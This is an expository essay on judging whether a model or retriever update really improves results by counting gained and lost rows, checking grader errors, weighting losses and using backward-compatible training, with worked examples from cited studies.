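Some faults are easier to find by comparing many models' answers to the same question. OpenEval looked for questions on which models with high overall scores did no better than weaker ones. Such a question may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, so it is a good place to start checking the grader. OpenEval also grouped the questions in a test of simple deduction according to which models got them right. The groups largely matched the answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep", a pattern that someone reading one model's errors would probably have missed. This suggests that the scores partly reflect each model's preference for certain animals.

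The usual objection to publishing rows is contamination. The questions and answers can end up in training data, and a later model may pass because it has memorized them. The position paper argues that open records also help developers filter test questions out of their training data and help outsiders check whether they did. It suggests holding back some questions, restricting access to registered researchers or releasing the data after a delay. It acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work.

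That reply is more convincing for benchmarks already public than for private ones, which lose much of their value once anyone can read them. An evaluator with a private test could instead publish each row's ID number and its score under each condition. Readers could then count the gained and lost rows, but they couldn't check the grader or judge how serious the losses were.

Privacy is a harder constraint for tests built from real conversations or medical records. Registration doesn't remove legal restrictions on sharing, as the paper acknowledges, so some rows must stay unpublished. An evaluator can still publish the counts by cause and severity, and have someone outside the team review a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

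Evaluators have already paid to generate the responses, so sharing them adds only the cost of converting, checking and uploading them. The paper acknowledges that maintaining a shared archive also requires lasting funds, which individual research groups may not have. These costs don't include human review. An archive can supply the inputs, outputs and scores for a counterexample table, but someone still has to read each row and judge whether the grader was right, what caused the failure and how severe it is.

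## Deciding whether an aggregate claim survives

An analyst who has confirmed 48 failures still has to say what they mean for the original claim. Someone who likes the new model can call 48 a small number and someone who dislikes it can call it a large one, and neither is breaking a rule if nobody wrote one down. The procedure below starts with the rule:

1. Write down the claim, and the result that would refute it, before reading any outputs.
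2. Count the gained and lost rows.
3. Run both models again to find out which changes repeat.
4. Check the grader on the gained rows as well as the lost ones.
5. Read a random sample of the rows where the scores agree.
6. Recompute the result from the corrected judgements.
7. Keep the claim, narrow it or withdraw it.

### Fixing the claim before the reading

An aggregate claim should come with a number that would refute it. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Their written procedure was to reject any candidate with a "measurable decrease" in correct answers. In practice, they applied a much stricter rule and rejected every candidate whose 90% interval included a decrease. They rejected Gemma 3 27B under this rule, although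 its estimated change was positive on both test sets (+0.6 and +3.4 points).

Either rule is reasonable. When the evidence is unclear, the written rule favours the new model and the one the team applied favours the old model. Nothing suggests that the team preferred either model, but an analyst who can choose between the rules after seeing the results can decide whether a model like Gemma is kept or rejected.

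The claim should also define a right answer. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied upgrades to retrievers, the parts of question-answering systems that find passages for a model to read. They replaced BM25, a long-established keyword method, with three neural retrievers and tested them on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. When a search counted as successful if its top ten results included at least one relevant passage, the replacements lost 1.9% to 2.4% of BM25's successes. When success required every relevant passage, they lost 12.3% to 17.3%.

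If the grader is a model, the claim should specify the grader's version and prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested the effect of replacing the model that judges search results with a newer one. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. If an analyst compares the old model's scores from last year's grader with the new model's scores from this year's, they can't tell whether the change of model or the change of grader produced a lost row, so both sets of outputs have to go through the same grader.

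Each of the five kinds of claim has its own deciding quantity:

| Claim | Quantity that decides it | Threshold to set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Better on average | Corrected net change, with its interval | The smallest gain worth claiming, which the whole interval should exceed |
| Better on most rows | Share of rows that reliably improve | Half of all rows, or half of the changed rows if the claim says so |
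| No worse on any row | Number of rows that reliably get worse | Zero, with the smallest drop that counts and the number of runs |
| Safe to substitute | Share of the old model's right answers that the new one loses, and gains per loss | The largest acceptable share, the relative cost of a loss, and any failure that rules the model out by itself |
| Better for a stated reason | Change on rows the cause should affect, minus the change on similar rows it shouldn't | The smallest difference that would support the reason |

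Testing can refute the claim that a model is no worse on any row, but can't prove it for rows outside the test.

One way to choose the largest acceptable share of losses is to measure how many rows a trivial change loses. Irankhah and Arif made slight changes to individual settings, one at a time, and each change lost 20 or 23 of BM25's 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia. The three neural retrievers lost between 63 and 97 of those successes. A company that adjusts such settings without a review already tolerates losses of about 1.4%, so it can start from that figure when setting a limit, and it has a reason to look harder at a replacement that loses 6%.

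The claim also determines which rows need fresh runs. To confirm individual losses, an analyst can rerun just the rows that changed. For a claim about an average, the analyst has to rerun every row or a random sample of all rows, because single runs miss many real changes.

### The invented evaluation, corrected

Suppose the review of the 1,000 invented questions had turned out differently than in the previous section. The grader again reports 80 gained rows and 60 lost ones. This net gain of 20 rows is too small to be firm evidence about other questions of the same kind, so the developer claims only that the new model gets more of *these* 1,000 questions right. Before the review, the developer decides that the smallest lead worth announcing is 10 rows.

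For simplicity, suppose that both models repeat their answers on every rerun, so the only errors left to find are the grader's. Two people read all 140 changed rows without knowing which model wrote which answer. On 30 of the 80 gained rows, the old model's answer was also correct and the grader had wrongly rejected it. On 12 of the 60 lost rows, the grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer from the new model. These 42 rows move to the group that both models got right. That leaves 50 real gains and 48 real losses, so the new model leads by 2 rows.

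The reviewers also read 100 of the 860 rows where the scores agreed. They found two hidden losses and no hidden gains. At that rate, the 860 rows would contain about 17 hidden losses, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 60.

| Stage of the review | Gained | Lost | Net | McNemar's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As graded | 80 | 60 | +20 | 1.7 |
| After checking only the lost rows | 80 | 48 | +32 | 2.8 |
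| After checking the gained and lost rows | 50 | 48 | +2 | 0.2 |
| With the estimated hidden losses | 50 | 65 | −15 | Not applicable |

The second line shows the result a developer would get by checking only the unwelcome rows. Every correction is right, but the lead grows by 12 rows and z passes the usual threshold of 1.96. A reader would think the review was careful and the improvement statistically significant.

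The third line already falls short of the 10-row lead, and the hidden losses probably put the new model behind. The developer should withdraw the claim, but the review doesn't establish that the new model is worse. Although people found no hidden gains in 100 rows, there could still be up to about 26 among the 860, which could put the new model ahead again. In the 240 rows that people read, the two models are level, with 50 gains and 50 losses. Reading the other 760 would show which model got more of the 1,000 right.

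Those 50 losses refute the claim that the new model is no worse on any row. They also matter to anyone considering replacing the old model with the new one. The developer could truthfully report that the review found no clear difference in accuracy and at least 50 questions that only the old model answers correctly.

Casey and colleagues correct for grader errors by having people judge only a sample of answers. They use the sample to estimate how often the automatic grader accepts right and wrong answers, then adjust every model's score accordingly. This assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every model. In this example, it rejected at least 30 of the old model's correct answers but perhaps as few as 12 of the new one's. An adjustment based on one shared rate would miss this difference and leave the lead at about 20 rows. An analyst who uses this method should estimate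 the error rates separately for each condition.

Another weakness of their formula is that it starts by giving each answer an even chance of being right. That is too pessimistic for the company's own test set, where people judged 40 of 54 answers to be correct. The assumption pulls every model's estimated accuracy towards 50% and makes the gaps between models look smaller, so the direction of the reported differences is more trustworthy than their size.

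### What a loss costs

So far, one gain has cancelled one loss. If a loss costs w times what a gain is worth, the change pays for itself only when:

gained / lost > w

The invented evaluation had 80 / 60 = 1.33 gains per loss before correction. A developer who weighted each loss 1.5 times as heavily as a gain would have rejected the new model without reading any rows. Correcting the changed rows lowers the ratio to 50 / 48 = 1.04. Including the estimated hidden losses lowers it to 0.77, so the new model is worse even if gains and losses count equally.

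There is experimental evidence that new errors can hurt users more than fixed errors help them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, paid people to play a game in which an AI adviser said whether each of 150 objects was defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and ignoring the adviser and working out the answer earned nothing. Halfway through, an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better than they would have without the update when it only removed old errors, but worse when it also introduced new ones.

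The payments explain much of this. Players who had learned where the adviser went wrong were ignoring it there, so a corrected error earned them nothing until they noticed the correction. A new error in a place they trusted turned a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16. Until players noticed the corrections, no number of them could offset that loss. The researchers chose the heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, and players had no way to spot a wrong answer, so the game doesn't supply a value of w for other settings. A new user, who has no habits to unlearn, might reasonably set w to 1.

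Search-engine researchers have used such weights for years. Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues (2015), in *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview*, describe a competition that scored each system against a baseline, query by query:

score = (sum of gains − (α + 1) × sum of losses) / number of queries

When α is 0, this is the ordinary difference between two averages. The organisers reported results with α at 5, which counts a loss six times as heavily as a gain of the same size. For right-or-wrong scores, w is α + 1.

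In *RAGFlip*, all three replacement retrievers beat BM25 on average on all three question sets, but their results differ under that weight. On Natural Questions, with ten passages per search, they had between 13 and 23 gains per loss and would pass easily. On HotpotQA, they had between 4.8 and 5.7 and would all fail. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, BGE had 184 gains and 28 losses, a ratio of 6.6, while the other two had just over 4.

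BGE's 6.6 is only slightly above 6, and chance could account for the difference. *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* shows that the weighted score can be turned into a paired t-test. For right-or-wrong scores on a large test, this comes to approximately:

z = (gained − w × lost) / √(gained + w² × lost)

When w is 1, this statistic is McNemar's z. For BGE on FiQA with w at 6, it is 16 / 34.5, or about 0.5, which is far too low to support the claim that the upgrade is worth its losses at that weight. On Natural Questions, BGE's z is about 10.

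A single weight also treats every loss alike. Casey and colleagues would rather their system said "I don't know" than gave a confident wrong answer, so they should count a right answer that becomes a refusal as a smaller loss than one that becomes an error. An analyst can give each kind of loss its own weight. Some failures, such as recommending a lethal dose, need a rule that applies no matter how many other answers improve.

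### Updates that lose fewer rows

If a model fails because of its losses, the developer can sometimes change the model instead of the claim. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce such losses, which they called negative flips, in image classifiers. Giving more weight to the training images that the old model got right had little effect on its own. Focal distillation worked better. It trains the new model to match the old model's outputs, with six times as much weight on the images that the old model classified correctly, so the training puts less emphasis on copying the old model's mistakes.

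On 4.9% of the test images, a ResNet-50 network with ordinary training was wrong where ResNet-18, the smaller network it replaced, had been right. Focal distillation reduced this to 2.9% but raised the overall error rate from 25.9% to 26.3%. Combining many networks into one classifier reduced these new errors further without raising the overall error rate, but it multiplied the computation required.

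Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied a similar idea to language models. They adapted Llama 1 and Llama 2 to HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations. Accuracy barely changed between the two, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of rows went from right to wrong. They then trained Llama 2's adapter, a small set of extra weights for the task, further. This training pulled the model towards the original adapted Llama 2 when it predicted the next word of a training example correctly, and towards the adapted Llama 1 when it didn't. Afterwards, 6.1% of rows went from right to wrong, and accuracy rose to 79.5%.

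An increase of nearly 7 points is surprising for a method meant to preserve old behaviour. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both models, though further training on the task may also have helped. The method worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate. When the old model, Phi 1, solved only 3.4% of a set of maths problems, the method hardly reduced the losses and lowered accuracy by 3 points. The researchers question whether compatibility is worthwhile in such a case.

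A retriever upgrade can keep some of the old retriever's results without any training. Irankhah and Arif combined the BM25 and neural rankings by scoring each passage 1 / (60 + its rank) in each list and keeping the ten passages with the highest total scores. On Natural Questions, this cut BGE's losses from 97 to 23, but the net gain fell from 1,177 to 873.

Whether a compatible version is better than the ordinary update depends on w. The last column below gives the break-even weight, the value of w at which gained − w × lost is the same for both versions.

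| Update | Ordinary version: gained, lost | Compatible version: gained, lost | Compatible version is better if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, images | 9.3%, 4.9% | 6.8%, 2.9% | 1.2 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 10.4%, 10.3% | 12.9%, 6.1% | Any weight |
| BM25 to BGE, Natural Questions | 36.9%, 2.8% | 26.0%, 0.7% | 5.1 |
| BM25 to E5, Natural Questions | 41.2%, 1.8% | 29.2%, 0.3% | 8.1 |

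For the image classifier, the compatible version is the better choice even if a loss matters only a little more than a gain. For the retrievers on Natural Questions, keeping the old results gives up so many gains that it is worthwhile only if a loss matters at least five times as much as a gain. The choice was easier on HotpotQA, because alternating passages from the two lists reduced the losses and raised the net gain for all three retrievers.

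Some methods let the developer set the weight on losses directly. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) tests rules for deciding which stored predictions to replace when a new image classifier arrives. One rule has an adjustable cost ratio, which controlled the number of losses in the paper's experiments without harming final accuracy.

A developer could also keep both models and send risky questions to the old one, but this requires predicting which rows the new model will get wrong after the old model got them right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such predictors in updates to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can inspect. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and programming, measures of how far the update had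 shifted the model's word probabilities added useful information more often. No measure was best for every task or every update, so a developer would have to test the predictors again after each update. Sheng and Lu describe their routing system as a proof of concept.

Keeping the old model also has to be possible. As *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out, once a commercial provider shuts a model down, every request to it fails. The customer then has to choose a replacement, and the old model is useful mainly for its saved answers, which can be compared with the candidates' answers. An analyst who wants to rerun lost rows on both models has to do it before the shutdown.

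### Objections to reading the rows

If every row counts equally, the average already includes the losses at their proper value, and objecting to a higher average because of 60 lost rows ignores the 80 gained ones. This argument is correct for the claim that a model is better on average, and for substitution when w is 1 and no failure is bad enough to rule the model out. Reviewers still need to read the rows in both cases, because the average is only as good as the grades behind it. In the invented evaluation, the reviewers rejected the claim by correcting the average, without having to give any row extra weight.

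A rule against losing any row would block nearly every improvement. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of images, so replacing one with the other would lose about 5.2% of rows if gains and losses were equal. Since the only sure way to lose nothing is to keep the old model, "no worse on any row" is unsuitable as a release rule for a whole test. It can work for a short list of rows that must never fail, such as questions about medication doses, if the developer writes the list before the update and reruns each row enough times. A developer who announces that an update has no regressions chose to make that claim and is still accountable for it.

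The most worrying objection is that a review lets analysts explain away rows they don't like. The 32-row lead shows that they can do this without misjudging any row, just by choosing which rows to check. Checking both gained and lost rows prevents this, and hiding the models' names makes it harder to favour one of them. The analyst can also publish every overturned grade with the reason. In the invented review, people overturned 30 of 80 gained rows (38%) and 12 of 60 lost rows (20%). The difference may be real, if the grader disliked the old model's style, but a gap that wide is a good reason to have another blind reader check the rows.

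Clear rules for judging answers leave less room for excuses. Three assessors at Casey and colleagues' company judged answers without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts. They disagreed about an answer that listed only some of the benefits available to someone who had taken voluntary redundancy. They first tried marking an incomplete list wrong only if the omission would cause the user a problem, but found too many ambiguous cases. They settled on the cruder rule that when a question asks for a list, an answer that misses any item is wrong. The assessors worked out their rules as they went, which could let a preferred result influence the rules. Practising on rows outside the review would avoid this.

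This objection matters most for claims that depend on very few rows. Excusing one failure can be enough to uphold the claim that a model is no worse on any row, while changing an average over 1,000 rows by one percentage point takes ten questionable decisions. A single row that decides a claim deserves more scrutiny than any of the 140 rows behind an average, preferably from someone outside the team that made the model.

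Finally, at three minutes a row, the 240 rows in the invented review would take each reader 12 hours. How many rows need reading depends on the size of the lead. The new model in that review was ahead by 20, so 20 wrong grades in its favour were enough to erase the gain, and the analyst had to read nearly every row that had changed. When E5 replaced BM25 on Natural Questions, it gained 1,422 rows and lost 63. Even if half of those gains were grading errors, it would still be ahead by 648. A random sample of 50 gained rows, with smaller samples of the others, would be enough to check that the grader wasn't wildly wrong.

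Casey and colleagues had people judge 146 answers and used the results to compare nine candidate models. That is little work for a service that handles millions of chats a month. But they compared averages and didn't count lost rows, so their method can't support a claim that users will keep the answers they rely on. To support that claim, someone has to read pairs of answers from each serious candidate. One confirmed loss refutes the claim that a model is no worse on any row, so reading can stop there.

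A developer who can't read any of the example outputs can still publish the scores, but can claim only that the new model scored higher under this grader, which is narrower than claiming that it gives more correct answers.
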